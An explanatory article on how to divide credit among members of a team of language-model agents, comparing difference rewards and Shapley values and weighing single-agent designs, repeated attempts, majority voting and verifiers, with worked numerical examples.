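# When multi-agent AI systems need credit assignment, and when a single agent is enough

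## What credit assignment among agents means

Credit assignment among agents is the problem of estimating how much each member of a team contributed to the team's result. Game theorists studied it as a problem of sharing the gains from cooperation, and computer scientists as a problem of training many programs on one score. It has come up again in teams of large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to respond to prompts with answers, code or commands.

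Take a team of three such models. A planner reads a hard mathematics question and writes a list of steps. A solver follows the steps and writes an answer. A checker reads the answer, looks for mistakes and sends comments back, and the solver may then revise. The team hands in one answer and gets one score, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score alone does not settle how much of a success belongs to the planner. For that one has to know how the team does with members missing, so suppose that its developer has measured this over many questions (the figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy):

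| Agents at work | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 0.6 |
| Planner and solver | 0.7 |
| Solver and checker | 0.8 |
| Planner, solver and checker | 0.9 |
| Any group without the solver | 0 |

Groups without the solver score 0 because nobody in them writes an answer.

### Agents, teams and things that only look like teams

An agent is a language model that runs with its own context (the text it can read as it writes), its own instructions and often its own tools, such as a search engine. Two agents may be copies of the same model. The planner and the checker, for example, could differ only in their instructions and what they have read. A multi-agent system, or team, has several agents, at least one of which reads what another has written. In a single-agent design, one agent does the whole task in one context.

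Larger teams often have an orchestrator, an agent that splits the task, delegates the parts to subagents and combines their reports. The team of three has none because its agents always work in the same order. It does have handoffs, where one agent passes a plan, a summary or a partial result to another.

In a debate, agents read each other's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds, which makes them a team. Self-consistency samples several answers from one model independently and takes the most common one. These copies are not a team, because none of them sees another's work. A verifier is a test, program or model that accepts or rejects an output regardless of its source. A checker that only returned "accept" or "reject" would be a verifier. The checker in the example also writes comments that change the solver's next draft, so it contributes to the answer, which raises the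 question of how much.

### What the shares are for

A developer who trains a team of agents needs to know which agents' behaviour to reinforce. Someone who combines several agents' answers to one question may want to give reliable agents' votes more weight. After a serious mistake, an operator or a customer will want to hold someone accountable. That starts with failure attribution, which identifies the agent and the step that caused the failed run, and may end with responsibility shared in different degrees rather than assigned to one party.

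Most of the theory comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The easiest scheme for a team is a shared reward, in which every agent receives the whole score for the joint result. Suppose the planner writes an excellent plan but the solver makes a mistake in the last line. All three agents receive 0, and the algorithm makes the excellent plan a little less likely. The effects of such mistakes average out over enough runs, but more agents make more mistakes, so the planner's own effect on the score is harder to detect.

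Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, identify two problems with scoring each agent separately on its own work. Individual rewards are often unavailable in cooperative tasks, and where designers do write them, they often fail to encourage an agent to give something up for the team. For instance, a planner rewarded for thorough plans has no reason to write a short plan, even when the solver would do better with one.

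A different credit problem is how to divide credit among one agent's successive actions. Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, call this problem temporal and the division of credit among agents structural. Working out which player mattered when a team of football-playing robots wins is a structural problem, while working out which of a checkers program's many moves won the game, and which nearly lost it, is a temporal one. They show how to translate the temporal problem into the structural one by placing a separate learner at every state the single agent might visit, so that a sequence of moves becomes one joint move by many learners.

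So a single-agent design avoids only half of the problem. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods for language models, Zhang (2026) writes that an agent that uses tools may take from ten to more than a hundred turns, and that if the whole run receives one score, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Most of the research is about this temporal problem. Four of the 56 core methods in the survey, which covers work up to July 2026, are for multiple agents.

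### Two ways to divide a score

Write $N$ for the full team and $v(S)$ for the score of a group $S$ drawn from it, which game theorists call a coalition. The difference reward of agent $i$ is the team's result minus the result had that agent been missing:

$$D_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

This is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 for the planner, 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 for the solver, and 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 for the checker.

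The difference reward suits training because the subtracted term, the score without the planner, does not depend on anything the planner does. If the planner changes its behaviour while the other agents keep theirs, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as the team's score, so the planner cannot gain at the team's expense. A shared reward has this property too, but Agogino and Tumer explain that the subtraction also removes much of the variation that other agents cause, so the difference reward reflects each agent's own effect more clearly.

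The three difference rewards sum to 1.2, though, and the team achieved only 0.9. This hardly matters for training, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to pay the agents' owners out of a fixed sum. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the extreme case of a group that produces 1 when complete and 0 when anyone is missing. Every member's marginal contribution is then 1, so paying each of them that amount would take more than the group produces.

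The Shapley value gets the sum right by asking what each agent adds when the team assembles one member at a time, and averaging over all the orders in which it could do so:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\sigma} \Big( v(B_\sigma \cup \{i\}) - v(B_\sigma) \Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents, $\sigma$ runs over the $n!$ orders in which they can arrive, and $B_\sigma$ is the group already present when agent $i$ joins. Three agents can arrive in six orders:

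| Order of arrival | Planner adds | Solver adds | Checker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, solver, checker | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Planner, checker, solver | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Solver, planner, checker | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Solver, checker, planner | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Checker, planner, solver | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Checker, solver, planner | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.05** | **0.75** | **0.10** |

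Each row sums to 0.9, so the averages do as well.

The two rules disagree because they credit joint gains differently. Of the 0.9, the solver earns 0.6 alone, 0.1 requires the planner and solver to work together, and 0.2 requires the solver and checker to work together. The Shapley value splits each joint gain equally between the two partners, which gives the planner 0.05, the checker 0.10, and the solver 0.6 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.75. The difference reward credits each joint gain in full to both partners, because removing either one eliminates it. This counts the 0.1 and 0.2 twice, so the credits add up to 1.2 instead of 0.9.

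Difference rewards can also miss a contribution altogether. Adding a second checker that catches exactly the same mistakes as the first leaves the team's success rate at 0.9. Removing either checker doesn't change that rate, so both have a difference reward of 0, although removing both would lower it by 0.2. Their Shapley values are about 0.033 each. Under either rule, the two checkers together get less credit than the single checker did. An agent that does harm, such as a checker that talks the solver out of correct answers, can get negative credit under both rules.

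The Shapley value gives more information than difference rewards but takes more runs to compute. Each agent is either in a coalition or out of it, so a team of $n$ agents has $2^n$ coalitions, which is 8 for three agents, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. Difference rewards need only the full team and one reduced team per agent, or eleven arrangements for a team of ten. Each arrangement also takes many runs. If the developer measures the rates of 0.9 and 0.8 on 100 separate questions each, the standard error of the gap is 0.05, half the planner's difference reward. The developer can sample coalitions instead of running them all, but this adds further error.

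### Where the two rules come from

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, and it is a central concept of cooperative game theory (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). Shapley wanted to measure what playing a game is worth to each player before play begins. His paper, *A value for n-person games* (reprinted 2009), derives the value from three axioms and shows that no other rule satisfies them. Modern treatments usually list four conditions: the shares sum to the total; interchangeable players get equal shares; a player who never adds anything gets nothing; and if two games are added together, the shares add too. One of the paper's stated assumptions is that one number per coalition adequately describes the game. This may not hold for a team of language models, because the score may depend on who reads whom and in what order, as well as on who is present.

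The difference reward came out of attempts to control large systems without central command. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, considered satellite networks, data routing and traffic. They asked how to turn one measure of the whole system's success into a separate goal for each learner, so that learners pursuing their own goals do not work against each other.

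A difference reward needs something to stand in for the missing agent, and Wolpert and Tumer's later experiments showed that the choice of stand-in affects how well agents learn. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, they simulated 60 agents, each choosing which nights of the week to visit a bar that was dull when nearly empty and unpleasant when crowded. Agents that learned from a shared reward, the whole group's enjoyment, did poorly in every version of the problem. Agents did well in every version when their difference rewards replaced the missing agent with an average visitor. When the replacement was a visitor who came every night, they did poorly in the versions where agents could attend on only a few nights.

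Foerster and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning with neural networks, in a method with the name COMA. They objected that a default action is hard to choose and that each difference reward needs an extra simulation. COMA instead trains a critic, a network that predicts the team's future reward $Q$ from the situation $s$ and the joint action $\mathbf{u}$ of all agents. The credit of agent $a$ is then

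$$A^a(s,\mathbf{u}) = Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u' \mid \tau^a)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, u')\big)$$

where $\pi^a(u' \mid \tau^a)$ is the probability that the agent, given its history $\tau^a$ of observations and actions, would have chosen action $u'$, and $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ is what the others did. In words, the method compares what the agent did with the average of what it might have done, while everyone else's actions stay fixed. The expression has the same form as the "aristocrat utility" of Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*. On small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit was an agent with a narrow field of view, COMA did better on average than other multi-agent methods that also train with a critic.

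A StarCraft unit picks from a short list of actions, but a planner can write an astronomical number of plans, too many to average over in the same way. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) therefore returns to Shapley's formula and explicit stand-ins. For a team of a planner, a database agent and an analyst, it proposes replaying the original run up to the missing agent's first turn, then having the remaining agents write new responses from there. An empty message or the output of a fixed reference model replaces the missing agent's output. This is one of several credit methods for training language-model teams, and the paper proposes it without experiments. It also leaves open which stand-in to use, which affects the result. If the planner and the solver alone reach 0.7, the checker's difference reward is 0.2, which measures the value of having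 a checker at all. If a small model takes over the checking and the team still reaches 0.85, the difference reward is 0.05, which measures the value of having this checker instead of the small model.

### Three views on whether to bother

If one agent can score 0.9 alone, there is no need to divide that score among three agents. On the first view, planning, solving and checking belong in one context, where no information can be lost in handoffs. The solver's score of 0.6 in the example does not count against this view, because that solver neither plans nor checks. A fair comparison would give a single agent all three tasks and as much computation as the team.

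A second approach is to keep only the solver and run it more than once. If its failures were independent and a test recognised every correct answer, at least one of three attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, which is higher than the full team's success rate. Both assumptions are strong, but where they roughly hold, a verifier or a majority vote picks the answer, and it doesn't matter which attempt produced it.

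The third view is that some teams do work that neither a single agent nor repetition can match, because their members have different information, tools or skills. A developer who wants to improve such a team has to know which member to change, and a shared score is a poor guide to that. On this view, estimating contributions is part of the effort of running a team.

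## The case for a single agent

A planner writes its plan from what it has read, so any information in the plan about the answer was already in the planner's context. The plan may also leave out something that matters. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) use this to prove that an ideal agent with the full context does at least as well as any team that answers from messages.

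### Messages cannot add information

Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in a single agent's context, including its own earlier reasoning, and $M$ the messages that a team's members pass on. The team produces its messages from the context, perhaps with some randomness, so $M = g(C)$. Someone who already knows $C$ learns nothing more about $Y$ from $M$. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then gives

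$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures how much the context $C$ reduces uncertainty about the answer $Y$. Suppose a question has four equally likely answers, and the context contains one fact that rules out two of them and another that rules out one of the remaining two. The context then carries two bits of information, enough to determine the answer. A message that includes only the first fact carries one bit and leaves two possible answers.

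A signal with more information does not always allow fewer errors, so the proof needs another step. Write $P_e(X)$ for the lowest error rate that any predictor could reach if it saw only $X$. Now take any rule for answering from the messages. A single agent with the full context can imitate it by first generating the message that the team would have generated and then applying the rule to that message:

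$$r_C(a \mid c) = \sum_{m} r_M(a \mid m)\; q(m \mid c)$$

Here $r_M(a \mid m)$ is the probability that the rule gives answer $a$ after message $m$, $q(m \mid c)$ is the probability that the team turns context $c$ into message $m$, and $r_C(a \mid c)$ is the resulting probability that the imitating agent gives answer $a$. The imitation gives the same answers with the same probabilities, so it has the same error rate. Since imitation is only one of the things a single agent could do with its context, its best error rate can't be higher:

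$$P_e(C) \leq P_e(M)$$

In the example, the lowest possible error rate is 0 when deciding from the context and 0.5 when deciding from the message. If the message mentioned both facts, both rates would be 0. A team can at best match the ideal single agent.

### More roles, same evidence

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a decision-theoretic version that covers more kinds of team. They model a team as a network in which each agent acts on the messages it receives and any evidence of its own. Messages never loop back, but the model still covers a team that revises its work if each turn is treated as a separate point in the network. Some evidence, such as the user's request, reaches every agent, and some, such as the result of a database query, may reach only one.

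Call all this outside evidence $E$, and compare the team with one central decision maker who sees all of it and always picks the action with the lowest expected loss. For any bounded loss function $\ell$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(A,Y)] \geq V(E;\ell)$$

where $A$ is the team's final action and $V(E;\ell)$ is the central decision maker's expected loss. The reason is much the same as before. The team's action depends on the right answer only through $E$, plus random choices that have nothing to do with the answer, so the central decision maker could always reproduce it.

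The result matters most for teams whose planner, worker and critic all read the same prompt and documents. Such roles add no evidence. Ao and colleagues show that designing a team of this kind amounts to choosing how to compress the shared evidence for whichever agent acts last. They also calculate what the compression costs. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the last agent gives to the right answer, a chain of messages from $M_0$ to $M_L$ adds

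$$V(M_L) - V(M_0) = \sum_{k=1}^{L} I(Y; M_{k-1} \mid M_k)$$

Each term is the information about the answer lost between one message and the next. No term is negative, so later agents cannot recover what an earlier handoff dropped. In the four-answer example, omitting one fact in a handoff loses one bit, and omitting the other in a later handoff loses a second.

A checker can't lower the best achievable loss by rereading the same material, but it can by running the code, because the result is new evidence. A single agent can run code too. In one experiment by Ao and colleagues, a single agent's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about invented entities rose from 24.3% to 82.7% when it could look them up. If a team has a search tool and the single agent doesn't, the team's higher score may come entirely from the tool. Ao and colleagues therefore recommend comparing designs only when both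 have the same outside evidence and the same limit on how much information reaches the final decision.

Their experiment on handoffs gives more dramatic results, which are easy to overinterpret. On 200 general-knowledge questions, the model gpt-4.1-mini scored 90.7% alone, 41.2% as a relay of two agents and 22.5% as a relay of five. Guessing would have scored 25%. But only the first agent in each relay saw the question, and few developers would build a team that way. When a relay of three passed on probabilities for the four options instead of prose, its accuracy on 50 of the questions rose from 58.1% to 75.2%. Some of that gain is unsurprising, because the probabilities amount to an answer, which the first agent in the prose relay was told not to give. Still, accuracy clearly depends on what the messages contain as well as on the number of handoffs.

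### What the proofs assume

Both proofs compare a team with an ideal single agent that uses the full context perfectly, has no limit on how much it can take in, and sees everything the team would see. Each of the main objections is that one of these assumptions is false.

Perfect use is the least realistic assumption. A mathematics question already determines its answer, so an ideal predictor never makes a mistake, however bad actual models are at mathematics. If the question is which two primes multiply to 8,633, a message containing "89 and 97" adds no information in the sense of the inequality, but it helps a model that can't factorise a lot. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes a measure of information that depends on what a reader with limited computing power can extract. By that measure, computation such as decrypting a message can create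 usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the same effect more cautiously, saying that processing creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use.

This objection removes the guarantee for single agents without giving one to teams, because a single agent can also factorise the number and write the result into its own context. The comparison then depends on how well each design uses its computation, which the proof does not address. Tran and Kiela state their claim for a fixed budget of reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but their derivation does not include the budget. The fixed-budget part of the case therefore depends on their experiments with equal budgets, which mostly favour the single agent.

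Models also overlook relevant passages in long contexts or get distracted by irrelevant ones, and Tran and Kiela concede that this can reverse their result. The inequality guarantees that $C$ carries at least as much information as $M$, but it gives no such guarantee for $\tilde{C}$, the part of the context that the agent effectively uses. A good summary may therefore be more useful to a model than the long text it summarizes.

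They tested this by corrupting the reasoning a model had written before its answer. The single agent did better when they masked 30% of the words or replaced them with random ones, but the team did better at 70%. When they deleted words or inserted irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead even at the heaviest level. Random damage is a crude substitute for what happens to a context over a long task, as Anchan and Sen (2026) point out in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. They propose a model in which reliability falls as the text accumulates.

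The capacity assumption matters even for a model that uses its context well, because every model has a maximum context length. Without such limits, neither a team nor a single agent would have an advantage. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) shows that a team whose members can pass on their full contexts can simulate any single agent, which is the converse of the result above. Differences appear when messages have to be short, which helps if they leave out clutter but hurts if they leave out something relevant. Stronger models gain less from removing clutter because they can already find relevant information in a cluttered context, so a single agent is more likely to be the better choice for them.

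*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes information that gets lost between agents from information that arrives but goes unused, and finds on synthetic tasks that models can struggle to use even a complete message. A failed handoff is therefore weak evidence that communication was the problem, because the same model might have overlooked the same fact in a single context.

The last assumption is that one agent could see everything. *PACE* (2026) lists several kinds of task that fall outside the argument, including those that require separate contexts, external tools running in parallel, or code running in isolation. If two companies each let only their own agent read their records, no single agent can have the central decision maker's evidence. But if one agent could make all the same queries in turn and take in the results, the proof still applies, and the team's advantage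 is speed.

### Decisions that do not fit together

The proofs concern questions with a correct answer. Much of the work people give agents has many acceptable results, and the difficulty is making the parts fit together. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) argues for using a single agent because of this difficulty, drawing on experience at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

Yan's example is building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. An orchestrator gives the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a final agent has to combine the two. He argues that sending both subagents the original request is not enough, because the task has usually developed over a long conversation and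 several tool calls, and any detail in them could affect what the task means. He therefore recommends sharing each agent's full trace, the record of everything it has read and done.

Even then, two subagents that work at the same time may choose different visual styles. Yan argues that actions carry implicit decisions, and that conflicting decisions produce bad results. This problem differs from lost information because it can occur even when both subagents fully understand the request. The request doesn't specify a style, and neither subagent can see a choice the other hasn't made yet. A single agent that draws the background first can look at it when drawing the bird.

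Yan supports the argument with examples from practice rather than measurements. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model carry it out, but the small model often misread slightly ambiguous instructions. By 2025, having one model do both was more common. Yan accepts one use of subagents, in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, where a subagent usually answered a well-defined question and wrote no code, and the main agent did not work in parallel with it. The details of the subagent's search stayed out of the main agent's context, which left more room for the task.

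Ten months later, in *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) accepted a wider range of teams. He gives several reasons why Cognition reconsidered them. Models had become better at using tools, recognising the limits of their own context and summarising their work for others. Use of Devin among the company's largest customers had grown about eightfold in six months, so managing agents and reviewing their work became a bottleneck, and some users had begun to build their own agent teams. Costs had also grown, which made it attractive to let a cheap model do most of the work and consult an expensive one.

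The advice changed because some of these teams worked. The clearest case is a reviewing agent that reads Devin's code and sends back comments. It finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program), and about 58% of them are severe. The reviewer did best when it started with none of the coding agent's context, contrary to the 2025 advice to share full traces. According to Yan, hours of work fill the coding agent's context with instructions, commands and abandoned attempts, and models make worse decisions as their context grows. The reviewer starts from the changes alone and looks up what else it needs. It can also question an unsafe instruction from the user that the coding agent followed.

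If Yan is right, this is the imperfect use of context that Tran and Kiela allow for. But he gives no figure for the same model reviewing its work in the old context, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the clean context. The coding agent's fuller context is still useful afterwards, when it decides which of the reviewer's comments conflict with the user's wishes or go beyond the task.

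Consulting a stronger model did not really work for Cognition's small model SWE-1.5, which was poor at judging when to ask for help and what to ask. Consultation worked well between leading models with different strengths. Giving the consulted model a copy of the full context was a reasonable solution, consistent with the older advice.

Yan did not withdraw his argument about conflicting decisions. He still recommends that only one agent at a time write to the shared work while the others contribute analysis, and he calls free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction". Cognition departs somewhat from this rule by letting a manager agent divide a large project among several copies of Devin, each of which carries out its own piece. Yan reports that making this coherent took more work than expected, partly because agents acted as if their subagents had information they had never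 been given.

### What a single agent saves

With a single agent, the developer doesn't have to divide a score among agents or run tests with some agents removed to estimate what each contributed. The agent's reward in training also doesn't depend on other agents' mistakes.

Failures are also easier to investigate with a single agent, because one trace shows each action and everything the agent had read before taking it. In a team, an investigator also has to work out which messages each agent received, and whether a mistake began with the agent that wrote a message or the one that read it.

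Using a single agent doesn't make it easier to divide credit among the steps of a run. Tran and Kiela examined 72 questions that a team of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents got right and a single agent of the same model got wrong. In nine of them, the correct answer appeared in the single agent's reasoning but not in its final response. If training gives each of those runs a score of 0, it discourages the reasoning that found the answer as well as the step that left it out.

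Long runs can also bring back the other half of the credit problem. When a task outgrows the context, Yan suggests having a separate model compress the history into its key events and decisions. He warns that this is hard to get right, and Cognition has trained a smaller model to do it. Anchan and Sen point out that such compression loses information, just as a handoff between agents does. The main model now depends on another model's summary, so the two form a small team. If the main model doesn't follow an instruction from early in the conversation, the developer has to find out whether the compressor left it out or the main model missed it.

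## The case for repeated attempts and a cheap check

When one agent attempts the whole task several times, no credit has to be divided among agents, but the developer still has to choose which result to keep. They can count how often each answer comes up or test the answers.

### Counting votes

Counting votes works under a condition that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. If each voter answers a yes-or-no question correctly with a probability $p$ above 0.5, and the voters' errors are independent, adding voters makes the majority more reliable. At $p = 0.6$, a majority of 3 voters is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. At $p = 0.4$, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and the same majorities are right 35%, 25% and 2% of the time.

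The condition is weaker when a question has many possible answers, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. If a model is right 30% of the time and its mistakes are spread over ten wrong answers at 7% each, the vote will pick the right answer with enough attempts. If 40% of its attempts give the same wrong answer, the vote will pick that one instead, and more attempts make this more certain.

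Voting over a few answers often improves accuracy. Across 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark that *PACE* re-analyses, accuracy averaged 67.0% for a single run, 71.5% for a debate among five agents, and 74.7% for a vote of five. But voting fails when the correct answer comes up rarely. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, and on many of them the model reached the right answer, but too rarely to win a vote.

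### Testing the answers

A check can find rare answers. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts is correct is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With a success rate of 0.2, at least one of ten attempts is correct 89% of the time, but a strict majority is correct less than 1% of the time. Best-of-$N$ selection scores all $N$ attempts with a verifier and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, the developer can stop at the first acceptance. With a perfect verifier, this takes five attempts on average at this success rate.

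Few verifiers are perfect. Suppose one accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts at the same 20% success rate, 200 are correct, and the verifier accepts 190 of those. It also accepts 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so only about 70% of the accepted answers (190 of 270) are correct. Further attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't raise that percentage. For 95% of accepted answers to be correct, the verifier would have to accept no more than 1.25% of wrong ones. If the agent instead got 80% of attempts right, 97% of the answers accepted by the original verifier would be correct.

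Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that accepting wrong answers limits accuracy in this way whatever the budget. They also account for the harm a wrong answer does when it passes the check. In the example, if that harm is more than about 2.4 times the benefit of a correct answer, the best number of attempts is zero.

A developer can also use a verifier to trigger a second attempt. Let $e$ be the agent's failure rate and $q$ the verifier's recall, the share of failures that it catches. If it never rejects a correct answer, and the retry is as good as the first attempt, the failure rate falls from $e$ to

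$$e(1-q) + q e^2$$

The first term counts failures that the verifier misses, and the second counts failures that it catches but the retry doesn't fix. With $e = 0.2$ and $q = 0.9$, the failure rate is 0.02 + 0.036 = 0.056. If the verifier also rejects 5% of correct answers, some of the unnecessary retries fail, but the rate rises only to 0.064.

Mistakes that the agent and the verifier share matter much more. For example, both may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Anchan and Sen represent this by multiplying the verifier's recall by the fraction of failures whose cause it doesn't share. If it shares the cause of half of them, effective recall drops from 0.9 to 0.45 and the failure rate after a retry is 0.128. The failure rate is also 0.128 if the verifier is independent but the retry repeats the mistake in 60% of the cases the verifier catches.

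### A million steps without an error

Repetition has had its most striking success with MAKER, a system that used the small model gpt-4.1-mini to complete a task of more than a million steps without a mistake (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). An agent that gets one step in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand mistakes in a million steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes $2^{20}-1$ moves, or 1,048,575. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

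MAKER uses new agents for every move. Each agent reads a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, then writes the next move and the resulting position. The system samples answers until one is $k$ votes ahead of every other, then passes the position from that answer to the agents for the next move.

Suppose that a vote is correct with probability $p$ and that all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that puts the right answer $k$ ahead has a mirror image that puts the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The first contains $k$ more correct votes than wrong ones and the second $k$ more wrong than correct, so the first is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely. The right answer therefore wins with probability

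$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Small changes in $k$ have a large effect on the chance that the whole run succeeds. If each vote is right 99% of the time, a lead of three leaves about one error per million steps, and the whole run succeeds about 34% of the time. A lead of four raises the success rate to 99%. For a fixed chance of overall success, the lead MAKER needs grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

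Meyerson and colleagues used $k = 3$. They also discarded badly formatted answers and answers longer than 750 tokens, because confused reasoning tended to produce both. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding the flagged answers mattered mainly because their errors clustered on particular steps. When the system tried to repair bad formatting instead, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. Even with these answers discarded, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

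MAKER is a team, because its agents read positions that earlier agents wrote. But nobody has to work out what each agent contributed, because a wrong vote loses. MAKER's handoffs are also unusually good, since each position contains everything the next agent needs. Anchan and Sen calculate that over a million steps, the voting error and the loss at each handoff must both be around one in a million or smaller. A prose summary would be unlikely to keep the loss that low.

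Few tasks resemble this one. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested how well the agents carried out a plan, not whether they could find one. The vote also counts only exact matches. If one agent had to write $m$ moves at once, all of them would be right with probability $p^m$, and the expected cost of reaching agreement would grow exponentially with $m$. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program can solve the puzzle, and a single agent with a code tool could write that program. Their claim that a monolithic single agent can't solve the puzzle applies to an agent that writes out every move. In early experiments, they let agents vote on how to break up large multiplications as well as on the answers, and they describe the results as promising.

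### Why shared errors put a floor under voting

MAKER had few steps on which the model was wrong again and again. On most questions that people care about, the same mistake tends to come back. Anchan and Sen use a common-shock model to show what this does to a vote. With probability $\rho$, every attempt is a copy of a single draw, right or wrong together. Otherwise the attempts are independent. If each fails with probability $\varepsilon$, a majority vote over an odd number $N$ of attempts fails with probability

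$$\rho\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\Pr\!\left[\mathrm{Bin}(N,1-\varepsilon)\le \tfrac{N-1}{2}\right]$$

The bracket is the chance that independent attempts contain too few correct answers for a majority. When $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5 this shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, but $\rho\varepsilon$ stays. For $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the failure rates are:

| Number of votes | Independent errors | Shared errors ($\rho = 0.3$) |
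|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.101 |
| 11 | 0.012 | 0.068 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.060 |

In this model $\rho$ is also the correlation between any two attempts. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the same point with variance. If each attempt is right with probability $p$, the variance of the share of correct votes approaches $p(1-p)\rho$ instead of zero as the number of attempts grows, so the majority can still be wrong even when there are many attempts. $N$ correlated attempts are equivalent to $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and no number of attempts is equivalent to more than 3.3.

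A developer can't work out the floor, the error rate that remains however many votes are taken, from the average failure rate and the correlation alone. With an average failure rate of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.3, Anchan and Sen's bound allows a floor anywhere from 0 to about 35%. Suppose a model fails 51% of the time on a third of the questions and 4% of the time on the rest. With enough votes it gets nearly all of that third wrong, which is worse than taking a single attempt. If it instead fails 44% of the time on just under half of the questions and never on the others, voting removes almost every error. The averages and correlations are about the same in both cases, but the floor depends on how many questions the model gets wrong more often than right.

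Different models often share mistakes too, which limits the benefit of polling several of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher when the models shared a developer or an architecture, and when both were accurate overall. If that pattern holds, votes from better models will be less independent.

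*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen voters with independent errors would have reached 98% even if each was right only 75% of the time. Giving better models more weight might have helped.

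Varying the instructions takes fewer resources than varying the models. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested this in a competition with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, one graphics processor and a five-hour limit. Eight attempts with the same prompt, followed by a vote weighted towards confident attempts, solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Three mixtures of different prompts solved 40, 40 and 38, well within the variation between runs. The alternative prompts mostly did worse than the original when used alone, so any gain in independence between attempts came with less accurate votes.

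The voting rule can also be wrong for the job. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied committees that approve or reject cases, using 174,384 votes from 28 models. A simple majority treats wrong approvals and wrong rejections as equally serious. Setting the required number of approvals according to how serious each error is reduced the loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale, most of an overall reduction of 15.7%, even though this method still assumed independent errors. Such a threshold reduces the harm from mistakes, but it can't correct an answer that the committee as a whole gets wrong.

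### How good real checks are

Proof checkers come closest to the ideal. A program such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, so false proofs don't pass, and a developer can keep sampling until a proof passes. A person may still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original question. Most work has no formal statement. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* that Lean can't process every mathematical proof.

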